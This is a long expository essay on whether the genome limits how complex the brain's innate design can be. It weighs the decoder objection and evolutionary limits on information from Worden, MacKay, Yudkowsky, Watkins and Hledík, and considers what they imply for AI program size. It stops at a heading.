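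The other dated predictions are easier to judge. The decade Markram had given for simulating a whole human brain passed without such a simulation. Myers predicted that by 2020 no computer would be able to take an unknown protein's sequence and derive all its functions, and he was right. But he had also listed protein folding as an unsolved first step, and late in 2020 DeepMind showed that its program AlphaFold could predict the shapes of most proteins accurately.

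Allen and Greaves held that advanced software would first require a scientific understanding of human cognition. Developers have since built systems with very broad abilities without that understanding, by training neural networks on huge amounts of data. Kurzweil had expected studies of the brain to speed up work on AI, but his forecast of human-level AI by 2029, which he repeated in a 2024 book, no longer depends on reverse-engineering the brain.

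### Misquotations, errors and open questions

The one-decade date was a reporting error. Myers misread Kurzweil as planning to build a brain from its DNA, which was understandable because Ganapati's article placed the genome arithmetic directly after a sentence about simulating the brain. Kurzweil did say that the brain's design is in the genome, and he made the same claim in his own words in 2011.

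Kurzweil's clearest error was his claim that lossless compression reduces the genome to 50 million bytes. The best program up to 2024 only reduced it to 539 million. His figure is, however, close to modern estimates of the size of the functional genome. He guessed that half of it was for the brain. Myers was wrong about the 12-byte protein, and wrong to think that a complicated process of development rules out any limit based on the genome.

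Kurzweil's conclusion that the brain's design doesn't require trillions of lines of code holds despite his mistakes. Even if every letter of the genome mattered and nothing could be compressed, 775 million bytes would come to 31 million lines at 25 bytes each, or about 1/30,000 of a trillion. Given the decoder objection, the conclusion would be wrong only if the cell and the womb supplied thousands of times as much of the design as the genome does. Neither man offered a way to measure what the cell and the womb contribute, or to estimate from a design's length how long people would take to discover it.

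## Whether the cell that reads the genome adds to the count

DNA can't build an animal by itself. It needs ribosomes, which are the cell's protein-making machines, and hundreds of other working parts that the egg must contain from the start. According to the decoder objection, a count of 55 to 83 megabytes for the functional genome leaves these parts out. That count uses a human egg inside a human mother as its reference machine, and if the machine itself contains a lot of design, the count is far too low.

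Noble and Bourret (2026) argue in *The principles of systems biology* that DNA is not the only carrier of inheritance. Genes are templates for RNA and proteins but not for lipids, the fatty molecules of cell membranes, and new membrane grows from existing membrane. DNA that replicates in a test tube picks up about one error every few thousand letters, which would put nearly a million errors in each copy of the human genome. Living cells make only about one error in ten billion letters. Mitchell and Cheney (2024), in *The Genomic Code*, describe a related school, Developmental Systems Theory, which treats the genome as one inherited resource among many, with no higher standing than the cell, its environment or, in some species, culture.

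None of these writers estimates how many bits the other sources add. One can still set rough upper limits, as long as one doesn't recount what the genome already determines.

### The machinery of the cell

A mother's cells make the ribosomes in her eggs from her own genes. Her genes also encode the enzymes that correct copying errors, so the accuracy of copying adds nothing to the description. Those enzymes normally repair a damaged strand of DNA by using the opposite strand as a template, not a second copy of the genome stored elsewhere. Genes don't encode lipids directly, but they do encode the enzymes that make them. Noble and Bourret themselves mention that lipids dropped into water form bubbles unaided.

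A cell needs ribosomes to make ribosomes. Compilers, the programs that turn source code into something a computer can run, have the same circularity. Many compilers compile the language they are written in, so the source code describes the compiler completely, but nobody can use it without a working copy. A working copy can also hold something that the source lacks. In 1984 the programmer Ken Thompson described a compiler with a hidden back door that it inserted into every later version of itself, even though the source code was clean. Cells might likewise carry something that the genome lacks.

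Experiments on bacteria suggest that the cell adds little to the count. Gibson, Glass and colleagues (2010) reported in *Creation of a bacterial cell controlled by a chemically synthesized genome* that they had built a genome of 1.08 million base pairs from a computer file and moved it into a cell of a related species. The cells then made only the new species' proteins, according to MIT Technology Review's *Rewriting Life*, and all traces of the old species were gone after a few divisions. In *Selection-free whole genome transplantation revives dead microbes*, Seidel, Assad-Garcia and colleagues (2026) reported transplanting genomes into cells that they had first killed by damaging the cells' DNA. So far the method works only between close relatives, and it would not reveal anything that the two species have in common. But bacteria have no brains, so whatever a human egg has in common with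 them does not include the design of one.

The transplanted genome also gives a rough size for the design of a decoder. Its 270 kilobytes or so specify the machinery that a bacterium needs to read and copy its own DNA. Human cells are more elaborate than bacteria, but so are the cells of baker's yeast, whose whole genome takes 3 megabytes. Human genes already specify a decoder, and counting a second one the size of the yeast genome would raise an estimate of 63 megabytes to 66. The genetic code, which matches each of the 64 three-letter words of DNA with one of 20 amino acids or a stop signal, takes only 64 × log₂ 21 bits, which is about 281 bits or 35 bytes.

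### Marks and structures in the egg

Epigenetic marks are chemical tags on DNA or on the proteins that package it. They affect whether a gene is active without changing its sequence. The best-studied tag is a methyl group, and the human genome has about 28 million sites where cells usually put one. At one bit per site, that is 3.5 megabytes for each of a person's two copies of the genome.

This ceiling is far too high, because the early embryo erases most of these tags and lays down new ones. The few that survive include imprints, which silence either the mother's or the father's copy of a gene. Humans have roughly a hundred imprinted genes, so a list of which parent's copy is silent would take about a hundred bits. Even those bits add little because, as Mitchell and Cheney note, the previous generation's genome directs the marks on egg and sperm DNA. It also directs which proteins go into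 the egg.

Some inherited structures are independent of the DNA sequence. Jose (2018), in *Replicating and Cycling Stores of Information Perpetuate Life*, describes classic experiments on *Paramecium*, a single-celled organism that swims using rows of tiny hairs. In a variant called twisty, four rows pointed the wrong way, and they still did after about 300 generations. Researchers produced the same effect by grafting a piece of one cell onto another the wrong way round. New rows take their orientation from old ones, much as each version of Thompson's compiler got its back door from the previous version. But a *Paramecium* has some seventy rows with two possible orientations each, so the pattern holds only about seventy bits.

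Jose takes the entire contents of the fertilised egg, and their arrangement, as the upper limit on the information in that first cell. A human egg contains something like a trillion protein molecules, and a list of each one's kind and position would fill several terabytes. Almost none of that information can be design, though, because the molecules keep moving. A typical protein drifts a thousandth of a millimetre in well under a second.

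The amount of each molecule is steadier. Recording the amounts of 20,000 proteins and 20,000 kinds of RNA to ten bits each would take 50 kilobytes. An organism may also need only part of what its first cell contains. Jose gives the example of the single-celled *Stentor*, which can regrow all its structures from a fragment 1/27 of its volume.

### What the mother supplies

Cloned fish are the best evidence that an egg can influence the body plan. Sun (2013), in *Cross-species cloning*, describes seven fish that grew from goldfish eggs after researchers had replaced the eggs' nuclei with nuclei from carp. Carp have 33 to 36 vertebrae, but the clones had 26 to 28, the same as goldfish, according to Science News' *Cytoplasm affects embryonic development*. (Noble and Bourret cite the experiment too, but put the clones about halfway between the two species, which makes the effect look smaller than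 it was.)

The goldfish egg evidently carried information that the carp nucleus lacked. The amount may have been small, since picking one number out of a dozen takes less than four bits. The information also came largely from a genome, because a goldfish mother's genes had directed the making of the egg. Some of it may have come from the mitochondria, which have their own DNA. In humans that DNA adds about 4 kilobytes.

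A mammal's fetus goes on exchanging substances with its mother for months, and Jose allows that the fetus could acquire more information that way. Egg-laying animals develop without this exchange, including crows and parrots, which are good at solving problems. A womb doesn't have to be very specific to the species it carries either. In 1984 a mare at Louisville Zoo gave birth to a zebra from a transferred embryo.

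The womb supplies things that a brain needs. Severe iodine deficiency during pregnancy, for example, can permanently damage a child's intelligence. But iodine is the same everywhere, and picking it out of the ninety or so natural elements takes less than seven bits. Similarly, in some reptiles the temperature of the nest determines whether an egg becomes male or female. The nest supplies one bit, and the genome has to contain the design for both sexes.

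### The laws of physics

Development depends on physics at every step, from the folding of proteins to the forces that make cells stick together. Mitchell and Cheney write that the genome only has to constrain these processes, whereas anyone who evolves artificial organisms in a computer has to supply a virtual physics.

The known laws of physics are short. The basic equations behind chemistry fit on a page, and the two dozen or so constants of particle physics, at a dozen digits each, take about a thousand bits. Even if the constants have infinitely many digits, it is very hard to believe that the later ones contain the design of the brain. The constants are the same for octopuses and people, whose brains differ because their genomes differ. Heat also jostles every molecule in an embryo far more than a change in the fiftieth digit would, yet identical twins, whose molecules have been jostled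 differently, end up with very similar brains.

The laws of physics have a short description, but nobody can simulate an embryo from them atom by atom because the computation would take too long. A usable program has to replace the chemistry with shortcuts, which can have long descriptions. AlphaFold contains about 93 million trained numbers, or 186 megabytes at two bytes each. That is more than twice the size of the functional genome, and it covers only the shapes of proteins, which physics produces in a cell without any stored model.

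### Useful specifics cost bits

One reply to the decoder objection doesn't require measuring the decoder. Byrnes compares development to the video game *Minecraft*, which builds a huge landscape from a short number called a seed. Suppose a player wants a particular arrangement of blocks at a particular place, and only one landscape in 2^100 has it. The player would have to try about 2^100 seeds, or roughly 10^30. If seeds are only 50 bits long, there are only 2^50 of them, so the chance that any of them works is at most 2^50/2^100, about one in 10^15. This holds however complicated the game's code is, provided that nobody wrote it with that arrangement in mind.

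The man-made bacterial genome of 2010 didn't work at first. After three months, the team found that a single letter was missing from one essential gene, according to Scientific American's *Man-Made Genetic Instructions Yield Living Cells for the First Time*. The cell's machinery could not make up for the missing letter.

Byrnes also gives an example from the brain. When a person is malnourished, a group of neurons in the hypothalamus, a region that helps regulate hunger and body temperature, acts on another group in the brainstem, and the body spends less energy keeping warm. He believes this connection is innate. The chemistry of proteins doesn't make it more likely than a useless connection, such as one that gives people goosebumps when they are hungry, so some part of the DNA has to specify it. If there are about a thousand such groups of neurons, naming two of them takes 20 bits, and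 DNA probably uses many more. With some 25,000 genes for the whole body, the genome can specify only a limited number of connections like this.

The proviso about the game's code may apply to cells. Evolution has had more than three billion years to tune them, so perhaps a cell is more like a game whose author did have the arrangement in mind. Programming languages also differ in how well they suit a given task. A language for matrix calculations can solve a system of equations in one line, while plain Basic needs a small program.

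Tuning helps a cell's descendants only if they inherit it, and nearly everything they inherit is in the genome or made under its direction. Evolution cannot tune physics. Chemistry may happen to suit brains, but nothing selected it for that purpose.

### A design that has to grow

Peter Robin Hiesinger, a neurobiologist who wrote *The Self-Assembling Brain*, agrees that the genome holds a short description of how to grow a brain, not a list of its parts. But in a 2022 podcast interview (Brain Inspired, *BI 124 Peter Robin Hiesinger*), he says that nobody can work out the result from that description without growing the brain. Each step of growth changes which genes are active in the next, and a cell may need an unlikely combination of about thirty proteins before it can use a particular part of the genome.

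*Constructive connectomics* proposes one way growth could turn a short description into a brain. As cells divide, their family tree produces gradients of gene activity across the brain. Growing nerve fibres can navigate by these gradients, so the embryo needs no separate map.

Hiesinger objects to AI researchers who conclude from the genome's size that a brain must learn everything. In TechTalks' *What AI researchers can learn from the self-assembling brain* (2021), he points out that a spider doesn't learn to weave a web, and that a gigabyte of genome "can produce much much more information through a growth process". One of his examples is Rule 110, a procedure for updating a row of black and white squares. Its rule table takes eight bits, yet it can carry out any computation.

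As with the program for pi, though, the long output has a short description. The pattern after a million steps can be reproduced from the rule, the starting row and the number of steps, which takes 20 bits to specify. To make Rule 110 do a particular calculation, somebody has to put the program into the starting row. Random noise in an embryo adds bits, but they are not design information.

Hiesinger concludes that there are "no shortcuts" to human intelligence, and that a machine would have to go through the growth process. If he is right, a short program could take a lot of computation to run and to find, but it would still be short. Developers have since got broad abilities from trained networks without any growth. This doesn't refute him, because he means specifically human intelligence, but it does suggest that general ability can come about in other ways.

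Mitchell and Cheney compare the genome to part of an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input, such as a picture of a horse, into a short list of numbers in a narrow middle layer and then reconstructs the input from that list. After training, the second half of the network, the decoder, can draw a new horse from such a list. In the analogy, evolution does the compressing, the genome is the list, and the cells of the embryo are the decoder. The numbers act jointly and seldom correspond to separate features of the horse, just as most genes affect many traits.

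Taken literally, the analogy would favour the decoder objection. The list for one horse may be a few hundred numbers, while the decoder can have millions of weights, which contain most of what the network has learned about horses. But Mitchell and Cheney say that embryos differ from autoencoders because embryos have to build their own decoders as they develop. The genome therefore corresponds to the list and most of the decoder's weights together. They also allow counting the genome and the egg together as the generative model.

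### The version that survives

The size of the genome doesn't prove that a program for a newborn's brain would fit in 83 megabytes on an ordinary computer. A program that simulated the physics might be close to that length, but it would be far too slow to use. A fast program would need shortcuts, and how much code they would take is unknown.

Even so, if we take as given the chemistry that all life uses, the innate design of the brain takes tens of megabytes at most to describe. Marks on the DNA, the contents of the egg and the mother probably add some kilobytes, though they might add several megabytes on the most generous assumptions. This limits how many separate, arbitrary innate features the brain can have, such as the connection between hunger and body heat, however complicated the decoder is.

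How far the limit applies to AI depends on how much of a cell's chemistry matters for thinking. If a neuron matters only because it turns incoming signals into outgoing ones in a fairly simple way, a few pages of code can replace it, and the program doesn't need to simulate protein folding. If intelligence depends on many details inside each neuron, the code has to reproduce those too. But the program can leave out what the genome specifies for the rest of the body, such as the kidneys. Tens of megabytes is a reasonable first guess for the program's length, but the true figure could be higher or lower.

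## Limits on how much design information natural selection can gather and keep

The amount of functional DNA in the genome limits the brain's innate design to tens of megabytes. Several theorists have looked for another limit by asking how much information natural selection could have put into a genome. If selection adds information slowly enough, or can protect little enough of it from random mutation, then nothing that evolved, including the brain, can be very complicated.

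Natural selection may be limited both in how many bits of information it can add per generation and in how many it can protect from the new copying errors that each generation brings. A species could have hundreds of millions of years to gather information and still hold very little of it, if errors arose as fast as selection removed them.

### One bit per generation

J. B. S. Haldane, a founder of population genetics, argued in 1957 that a better variant of a gene can take over a species only if the individuals with the old variant die without children or leave fewer descendants than the rest. He estimated that each replacement requires about thirty times as many deaths as there are individuals alive at any moment, and concluded that a species could sustain about one replacement every 300 generations.

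In 1961, Motoo Kimura measured in bits the information that natural selection gathers. If a variant spreads from one individual in eight to all of them, selection has picked one possibility out of eight, which is log₂ 8, or three bits. He estimated that higher organisms had gathered about 100 million bits, or 12.5 megabytes, since the Cambrian period began more than 500 million years ago.

Worden (2022), in *A Speed Limit for Evolution*, restates a limit that he first derived in 1995. If couples have N children on average and the population stays the same size, two of every N children go on to breed, and the species gains at most

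log₂(N/2) bits per generation.

With sixteen children per couple, one in eight survives and the limit is three bits. With four children, it is one bit. All of a species' traits share this limit. Suppose one variant protects against malaria, another sharpens eyesight, and one child in eight has each of them. Only one child in 64 has both, so fixing both at once would mean losing 63 of every 64 children.

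Worden measures information in bodies and behaviour, not in DNA. If half a species has blue eyes and half has brown, and later all have blue, the species has gained one bit. It also gains a bit if the spread of body weights around the average shrinks from 10 kilograms to 5. The limit applies only to the average rate of gain over the long run. Moles that had lost their eyes but kept the genes for them could regain eyes in a few generations, far faster than the limit allows, because selection produced those genes long ago.

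He then applies the limit to brains. Trilobites had complex eyes 540 million years ago, and presumably had brains too. Animals have gone through roughly 100 million generations since. If a tenth of a bit per generation went into the nervous system, the design of any animal's brain would take at most about 10 million bits, or 1.25 megabytes. The tenth of a bit is only his illustration, but even the full bit per generation would give 12.5 megabytes, well below the 55 to 83 megabytes of functional DNA. If the speed limit were well established, it would be one of the best arguments that general intelligence has a short description.

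### MacKay's faster rate

In 1999 the physicist David MacKay published a model in which sexual species evolve far faster. Each genome has G positions, each either good or bad, and an individual's fitness is its number of good positions. In every generation the population doubles, then the less fit half dies.

If a genome has G = 100 million positions, each set at random, the average individual has 50 million good ones, with a standard deviation of √G/2, or 5,000. The better half of a bell curve averages about 0.8 standard deviations above the mean, so if only that half survives, the survivors average about 4,000 more good positions than their generation as a whole. Their children inherit the higher average and vary about as much as before, because recombination shuffles the parents' genes into new combinations. The next generation can therefore gain thousands more. MacKay concluded that a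 sexual population can gain on the order of √G bits per generation. Without recombination, children differ from their parents only by new mutations, and the population gains at most about one bit per generation.

These "bits" count good positions, though, and a good position amounts to less than a bit of information. Wei Dai, a computer engineer, illustrated this with a puzzle in the discussion under *Natural Selection’s Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*. A student knows none of the answers to a long true-or-false test. A friend has the key but can send only one bit. The friend's best message is whether "true" or "false" is the more common answer, which the student then gives every time. On a test of 10,000 questions, this earns about 40 more marks than guessing would.

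The measure D gives a fairer count by comparing what evolution produces with selection to what it would produce without it. If a position is good with probability 1/2 + d, and d is small, that position contributes about 2.9d² bits to D. In MacKay's model with thorough shuffling, d is about 0.4t/√G after t generations. Summed over all G positions, D is roughly 0.46t² bits, independent of G. The first generation's gain of 4,000 good positions therefore adds only about half a bit.

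But the total grows with the square of time. After ten generations it is 46 bits, while Worden's limit for four children per couple is ten. After a thousand generations it is about 460,000 bits, while the limit is a thousand. MacKay's √G overstates the gain in information, but his model still exceeds Worden's limit by the third generation.

*Recombination dramatically speeds up evolution of finite populations* reports a similar effect in a model of bacteria that pick up DNA from their surroundings. The paper relates this result to laboratory experiments on microorganisms in which recombination helped more in larger populations. Like MacKay's model, this one has a smooth fitness landscape, meaning small genetic changes have small effects on fitness.

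### Worden's reply

Worden thinks this smoothness is absurd. A protein works only if it folds into the right shape, and that shape is nothing like a sum of contributions from separate letters of DNA. In the Krebs cycle, a loop of reactions that cells use to get energy from food, every enzyme has to work. Fitness is then more like a product than a sum, because one failed enzyme can reduce it to zero. He argues that brains are delicate in the same way, because cells of one type must connect to cells of a second type but not to cells of a third.

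Part of this objection doesn't affect MacKay's argument, because taking logarithms turns a product into a sum and his model uses fitness only to rank individuals. If each good position multiplies an animal's expected offspring by 1.001, the animal with the most good positions still ranks first. The objection matters where a single fault cancels the benefit of all the other good positions. Such faults exist, but living members of a species already have a working Krebs cycle and mostly differ in smaller ways. Hledík and colleagues note that whole-genome studies often find traits influenced by many variants, each with a small effect.

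Worden also gives the example of a fish that would have 20% more offspring if it had an organ for sensing electric fields, which needs 40 bits of new design. The chance of getting all 40 bits right by chance alone is about one in a trillion, so the organ has to evolve in steps, say ten steps of four bits that each add 2% more offspring. One in sixteen fish already have the right four bits for the first step by chance. With a 2% advantage, their descendants need about 130 generations to become half of the population. Ten steps therefore take about 1,300 generations, a rate of 0.03 bits per generation, and Worden can think of no way for sexual reproduction to shorten that time.

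The arithmetic is sound for one organ whose parts have to evolve in order. But in the same 1,300 generations the fish can also evolve a better liver, better hearing and more resistance to parasites, and recombination combines these improvements in the same animals. The example therefore limits how fast evolution can complete a single long sequence of improvements, but not how many sequences can proceed at once in a species.

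His better objection is that real species have much less genetic variation than MacKay's model assumes. In the model, about half of the population starts with the good version of any given position, whereas two copies of the human genome differ at roughly one letter in a thousand. Once selection has used up the existing variation, further gains depend on useful mutations, which are rare. The fast rate therefore applies only while a population has plenty of variation, and no species could sustain it for long.

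Worden concedes that his derivation was not rigorous. Wei Dai found that the 1995 paper's treatment of recombination relied on what Worden had called a "powerful plausibility argument". The speed limit reasonably describes evolution that depends on one strongly favoured change after another, but nobody has shown that all evolution has to work that way.

### Yudkowsky's 25 megabytes

The maintenance limit starts from another of Haldane's results, published in 1937. Suppose that copying errors break a certain site in a fraction μ of births, and that a broken copy reduces its carrier's chance of reproducing by a fraction s. Broken copies accumulate until selection removes as many as mutation adds. If q is the fraction of the population with a broken copy, that happens when

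sq = μ, or q = μ/s.

Let μ be one in 100 million. If the fault reduces reproduction by 1%, one individual in a million has it. If it reduces reproduction by 0.01%, one in 10,000 has it. In both cases, the population loses one in 100 million of its offspring to the fault each generation. Biologists call the total loss from all such faults the mutation load, and they summarize Haldane's result with the slogan "one mutation, one death".

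Yudkowsky used the slogan in *Natural Selection’s Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* to calculate how much DNA mammals can maintain:

1. Selection among mammals supplies about one bit per generation, enough to eliminate half of the children.
2. Copying introduces about 10⁻⁸ errors per base per generation.
3. Every harmful error costs one death, however mild it is, so every meaningful base uses up the same amount of selection.
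4. One bit divided by 10⁻⁸ errors per base gives 10⁸ bases.
5. At two bits per base, that is 200 million bits, or 25 megabytes.

A base counted as meaningful if changing it would harm the organism. When a commenter pointed out that evolution often copies a whole gene and then modifies the copy, Yudkowsky agreed that this easily produces new working DNA. But selection then has to protect both genes, so the total would still be subject to the limit. The number was Yudkowsky's own, but he took the general idea from the biologist George Williams, who argued in 1966 that most species reached their limit long ago and have since only exchanged old complexity for new.

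The computer scientist Scott Aaronson first objected to the post, then reread it. He wrote that if the post was right, either computers should find it easier than expected to overtake billions of years of evolution, or "25MB is enough for pretty much anything!"

### Why the calculation failed

Yudkowsky wrote a short program to check the result. Each pair of parents had four children, the program shuffled the parents' genes at random, and the fitter half of the children survived. By his reasoning, the population could maintain 10 bits at a mutation rate of 0.1, but in the simulation it seemed to maintain 20.

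Wei Dai rewrote the program to run faster and gave it 1,000 individuals with 1,000 positions each. He varied the mutation rate, μ, from 0.03 to 0.14 and found that the number of good positions rose with 1/μ², not 1/μ. A population of 100 kept about a third fewer good positions but followed the same rule. At a mutation rate of 0.005, Yudkowsky's formula allows 200 good positions, but the simulated population kept about 947 out of 1,000.

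The mistake is in the third step. Even if a mutation causes one death, that death can remove many other mutations too. A commenter gave the example of two stags, one with a lucky set of genes and one with a poor set. If only the lucky one mates, the other's failure to reproduce removes all its bad variants at once. Wei Dai gave a numerical example in which two parents, each with 100 good genes and 100 bad ones, have four children. Two of the children get 110 good genes and 90 bad ones, and the other two get the reverse. If the second pair dies, the average number of bad genes falls by ten in one generation.

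LessWrong's wiki derives the corrected rule. Suppose the average individual has M harmful mutations and mating is random. The number then varies by about √M from one individual to the next, so killing the worse half reduces the average by about √M. Mutation adds μG new faults per individual in a genome of G meaningful bases. The population is in balance when the two are equal. If M is a fixed share of G, then, leaving out constants,

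μG = √G, and therefore G = 1/μ².

With a mutation rate μ of 10⁻⁸, the limit on genome length G is 10¹⁶ bases, about three million times the length of the human genome. As far as mutation is concerned, every base in the human genome could be meaningful.

If all 3.1 billion bases mattered, each person would be born with 62 new harmful mutations, 31 in each copy of the genome. When people carry an average of M harmful mutations, selecting the better half lowers that average by 0.8√M. This offsets the 62 new mutations when M is about 6,000, or one in a million bases across both copies. Real selection is much less accurate, because chance kills healthy animals too. If the correlation between an animal's harmful mutations and its place in the ranking were only 0.1, M would be 600,000, or about one base in 10,000.

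This result depends on sexual reproduction. When another commenter changed the program so that individuals reproduced alone, the amount of information the population could maintain fell by a factor of about three and no longer followed the inverse-square rule.

Yudkowsky withdrew the figure in an addendum, saying that "only the math I tried to calculate myself should be regarded as having failed". He advised readers to cite Williams's arguments and the small number of human genes instead. He still doubted that the whole genome was meaningful, because he could not see why it would then have fewer than 25,000 genes. Comparisons between species support that doubt, but they also show at least 332 million constrained bases in the human genome, more than the 100 million his bound allowed. Humans therefore appear to be the kind of organism Aaronson had asked about, one with more than 25 megabytes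 of functional DNA.

The same correction weakens Graur's argument that mutation load prevents at least 75% of the human genome from being functional. Standard load calculations compare the average person with an imaginary one who has no harmful mutations. If each person has 62 new harmful mutations with independent effects, the average person's fitness would be about e⁻⁶² times that of the imaginary person, or roughly one part in 10²⁷. But real people don't have to compete with someone free of harmful mutations, because no such person exists. Hledík and colleagues cite a 2020 analysis by Galeota-Sprung, Sniegowski and Ewens, who concluded that mutation load does not severely limit the functional share of the genome. This does not affect the estimates of 55 to 83 megabytes, which come from observed patterns of mutation rather than a theory of how much load people can bear.

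### Breeding flies to send a message

Aaronson had noticed that an error-correcting code might be another way around the 25-megabyte limit. These codes add redundancy to a message so that the receiver can repair damage. A genome with one could hold far more than 10⁸ bits despite its copying errors. Aaronson thought it unlikely that such a code had ever evolved, and Yudkowsky agreed.

A result from the following year suggests that sexual species could have something similar. Watkins, in *Selective Breeding analysed as a Communication Channel*, imagines an imprisoned geneticist, Alice, who wants to send a message to her colleague Bob. She can catch fruit flies in her cell and choose which ones breed, but can't edit their DNA. On an agreed day she releases the flies, and Bob catches one and reads its genome. The number of bits she can send this way is the amount of information that selection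 can put into a genome. Bob may catch only one fly because every member of a species has to contain the design of the species, whereas a whole swarm could carry a message that no single fly contained.

One method is to use a short genome and get every position exactly right. If the mutation rate is u and the genome has L positions, a fraction of about e^(−uL) of the offspring have no new errors. Alice can discard half of them in each generation, so more than half must be perfect, which requires

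L < (ln 2)/u.

The chemist Manfred Eigen found this kind of limit in the 1970s while studying the origin of life. Beyond it, errors build up faster than selection can remove them. At a mutation rate of 10⁻⁸, the limit is 69 million positions.

Alice can do much better with a very long genome in which selection makes each position only slightly more likely to be right than wrong. A position that is right 51% of the time holds almost no information alone, but ten million of them hold about 2,900 bits. Watkins shows that the total for a sexual population can reach about 0.11/u² bits, the same inverse-square dependence on u that Wei Dai found. Mutation keeps damaging individual positions, but the message survives because it is spread over so many, as in an error-correcting code. For an asexual population, the limit is only of the order of (ln N)/u, where N is the population size.

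Selection can maintain the full 1/u² only in a population larger than about 1/(4u), which is 25 million when u is 10⁻⁸. Geneticists usually put the effective size of the ancestral human population, roughly the number of breeding individuals, at about 10,000. With that number, Watkins's equations give about 460 billion bits, some seventy times the capacity of the human genome. So even a population this small doesn't support the argument that selection can maintain only a little information.

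Watkins's model shows what is possible with the most helpful kind of selection. He says he does not know whether spread-out codes like this evolve by themselves, or whether they would last if they did. An embryo would also have to use instructions that are the sum of thousands of weak influences. Many traits, such as height, have a large number of small genetic causes, which suggests that embryos can do this at least for quantities. It is less obvious how a spread-out code could specify which cells connect to which.

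### A general bound on the speed of selection

Hledík and colleagues later proved a speed limit that covers strong and weak selection, with or without sex. It uses the measure D and has the form

gain in D per generation ≤ kN⟨C⟩.

N is the population size, and k is 1 for asexual species and 2 when selection acts on both parents. C is the cost of selection, meaning how unequally individuals reproduce, and the brackets indicate its average. If x_g is the share of the population with genotype g, and w_g is that genotype's number of offspring relative to the average, then

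C = Σ x_g w_g log₂ w_g.

If half the population has no offspring and the other half has twice the average, C is one bit. The limits from Kimura's time would allow a gain of about one bit from this much selection. The new bound allows N bits, or 2N with sexual reproduction. In a population of 10,000, the new bound is about four orders of magnitude higher.

The early limits were so tight because they left out chance. Suppose one individual in 100 has a useful variant. If selection allows only that individual to reproduce, the variant takes over in one generation. This requires log₂ 100, or about 6.6, bits of selection, and the population gains the same number of bits of information. Under gentle selection, a population can gain up to 100 bits for every bit of selection, because variants spread and disappear by chance anyway and selection only has to shift the odds toward the useful ones. The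 extra selection in the drastic case mostly makes the variant spread faster.

Hledík and colleagues illustrate the bound with an effective population of 10,000, k = 2 and an average cost of 0.03 bits. The bound is then 600 bits per generation, or 6 × 10⁸ bits in a million generations. That is 75 megabytes, about the size of the whole functional genome. At one bit per generation, gathering that much information would take 600 million generations.

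They don't believe this happened. Some selection was probably strong and therefore wasteful, and changing conditions must often have reversed earlier gains. Mutation supply is another obstacle. In one of their simulations, where most useful variants have to arise by mutation, information builds up over about 1/μ generations, which is 100 million at the human mutation rate. In a million generations, a given site has about a 1% chance of mutating even once along a line of descent. Real species therefore probably never came near the ceiling of 600 bits per generation. The true rate is unknown, but the mathematics no longer limits it to one bit per generation.

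### How much selection can maintain

There is no general theorem for maintenance yet, but Hledík and colleagues solved the case of a single site with two variants. Strong selection removes harmful mutations as soon as they arise, and each bit of cost maintains about (ln 2)/μ bits. When selection is weak, each bit of cost maintains up to N/(μ(1 + 4Nμ)) bits. Selection changes from weak to strong at about Ns = 1, where a variant's advantage s equals one divided by the population size N.

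The table applies these formulas, and the asexual limit from Watkins, to a mutation rate of 10⁻⁸ and a population of 10,000.

| Case | Formula | Bits | Bytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong selection, per bit of cost | (ln 2)/μ | 69 million | 9 megabytes |
| No recombination, at any cost | of the order of (ln N)/μ | about 900 million | about 115 megabytes |
| Weak selection with recombination, per bit of cost | N/(μ(1 + 4Nμ)) | 1 trillion | 125 gigabytes |
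| Capacity of the human genome, for comparison | 2 bits per base | 6.2 billion | 775 megabytes |

They also simulated 1,000 weakly selected sites together, in a population of 40 individuals with free recombination and a mutation rate of 0.0005. Each good variant multiplied an individual's fitness by 1.01. Worden called this kind of fitness, known as multiplicative, the least one should assume. Each site ended up with about 0.09 bits of information, which means that it had the good variant about two-thirds of the time. Together the sites had 88 bits. A random genome would have 500 good sites, give or take about 16, so chance alone would practically never produce the roughly 670 found in this population. Selection of 0.0012 bits per generation maintained this state, about a fiftieth of what the strong-selection formula would require.

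The advantage has limits. When the researchers raised total selection to about 0.1 bits per generation or more, sites began to interfere with one another, because good variants often occurred in the same individuals as bad ones. Without recombination, the population maintained less information at every level of selection. Effects that depend on particular combinations of genes could also make information harder to maintain. Hledík and colleagues warn that much more work is needed before anyone can say how much information a real genome contains.

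It is also uncertain how much human DNA is under weak selection in their sense. For a population of 10,000, the boundary of weak selection is a fitness effect of one part in 10,000. Most of the harmful noncoding mutations that Di and colleagues studied have effects below one part in 1,000, so many could fall on either side of that boundary.

### Whether evolution was too weak to build a complicated brain

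The maintenance argument is now much weaker. Hledík and colleagues point out that for a sexual species, the length of the genome is a tighter limit than the mutation rate. A version of Yudkowsky's bound still holds for DNA that must be exactly right. If any error at a site kills the embryo, and half the offspring have to survive, there can't be many more than (ln 2)/μ such sites. That is 69 million bases, or 17 megabytes, close to his figure. Watkins accepts the same limit for basic parts of the cell. But most functional DNA seems to need less precision, and a brain can work tolerably well with many small faults in its design.

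The speed argument is somewhat stronger, because the general bound is so loose that real evolution may still be slow. Yudkowsky noted that biologists do not see species gaining thousands of bits per generation. Wei Dai replied that useful mutations might be rare. But even a slow rate can produce a large total over enough time. Human ancestors were single cells for most of the history of life, and single cells can go through hundreds of generations in a year. Selection could have gathered a lot of design information before brains existed, and brains could then reuse it.

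Aaronson gave another reason, in his first objection, why slow selection doesn't imply a short description. If a programmer lets a machine produce random code and corrects only a few bits, the finished program may depend on far more bits than the programmer chose, because later parts come to rely on whatever random code was there first. Evolution also builds on its accidents. A copy of the brain might have to include them all, though someone designing a mind from scratch could replace many of them with something simpler.

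The evidence for a short innate design therefore comes from the measured size of the functional genome, and the theory of selection adds very little to it. Limits on how fast selection can gather information are more useful over short periods, when a species has had few generations and few new mutations. The human line has had only a few hundred thousand generations since it split from the chimpanzee line.

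## What the short time between apes and humans implies

Humans have travelled to the Moon and chimpanzees still crack nuts with stones, yet both descend from an ape that lived in Africa about six million years ago. *Complete sequencing of ape genomes* (Yoo, Rhie and colleagues, 2025) dates the split to between 5.5 and 6.3 million years ago, and other estimates range from five to eight million. At 27.5 years per generation, six million years is about 220,000 generations.

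Yudkowsky and others have treated this as evidence that the decisive step toward general intelligence was small. Their argument runs:

1. The common ancestor could not do science or build complex technology, and chimpanzees still can't.
2. Evolution has had too little time since the split to add much to the brain's design.
3. Whatever it added made the difference between an ape and a scientist.
4. So the key ingredient of general intelligence has a short description.

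If evolution added one bit of information per generation, it would have added 27.5 kilobytes, or about 700 lines of code. But evolution can in principle add information hundreds of times faster, so the number of generations alone does not show how small the addition was. The genomes are better evidence of its size.

### Nielsen's 25 million words

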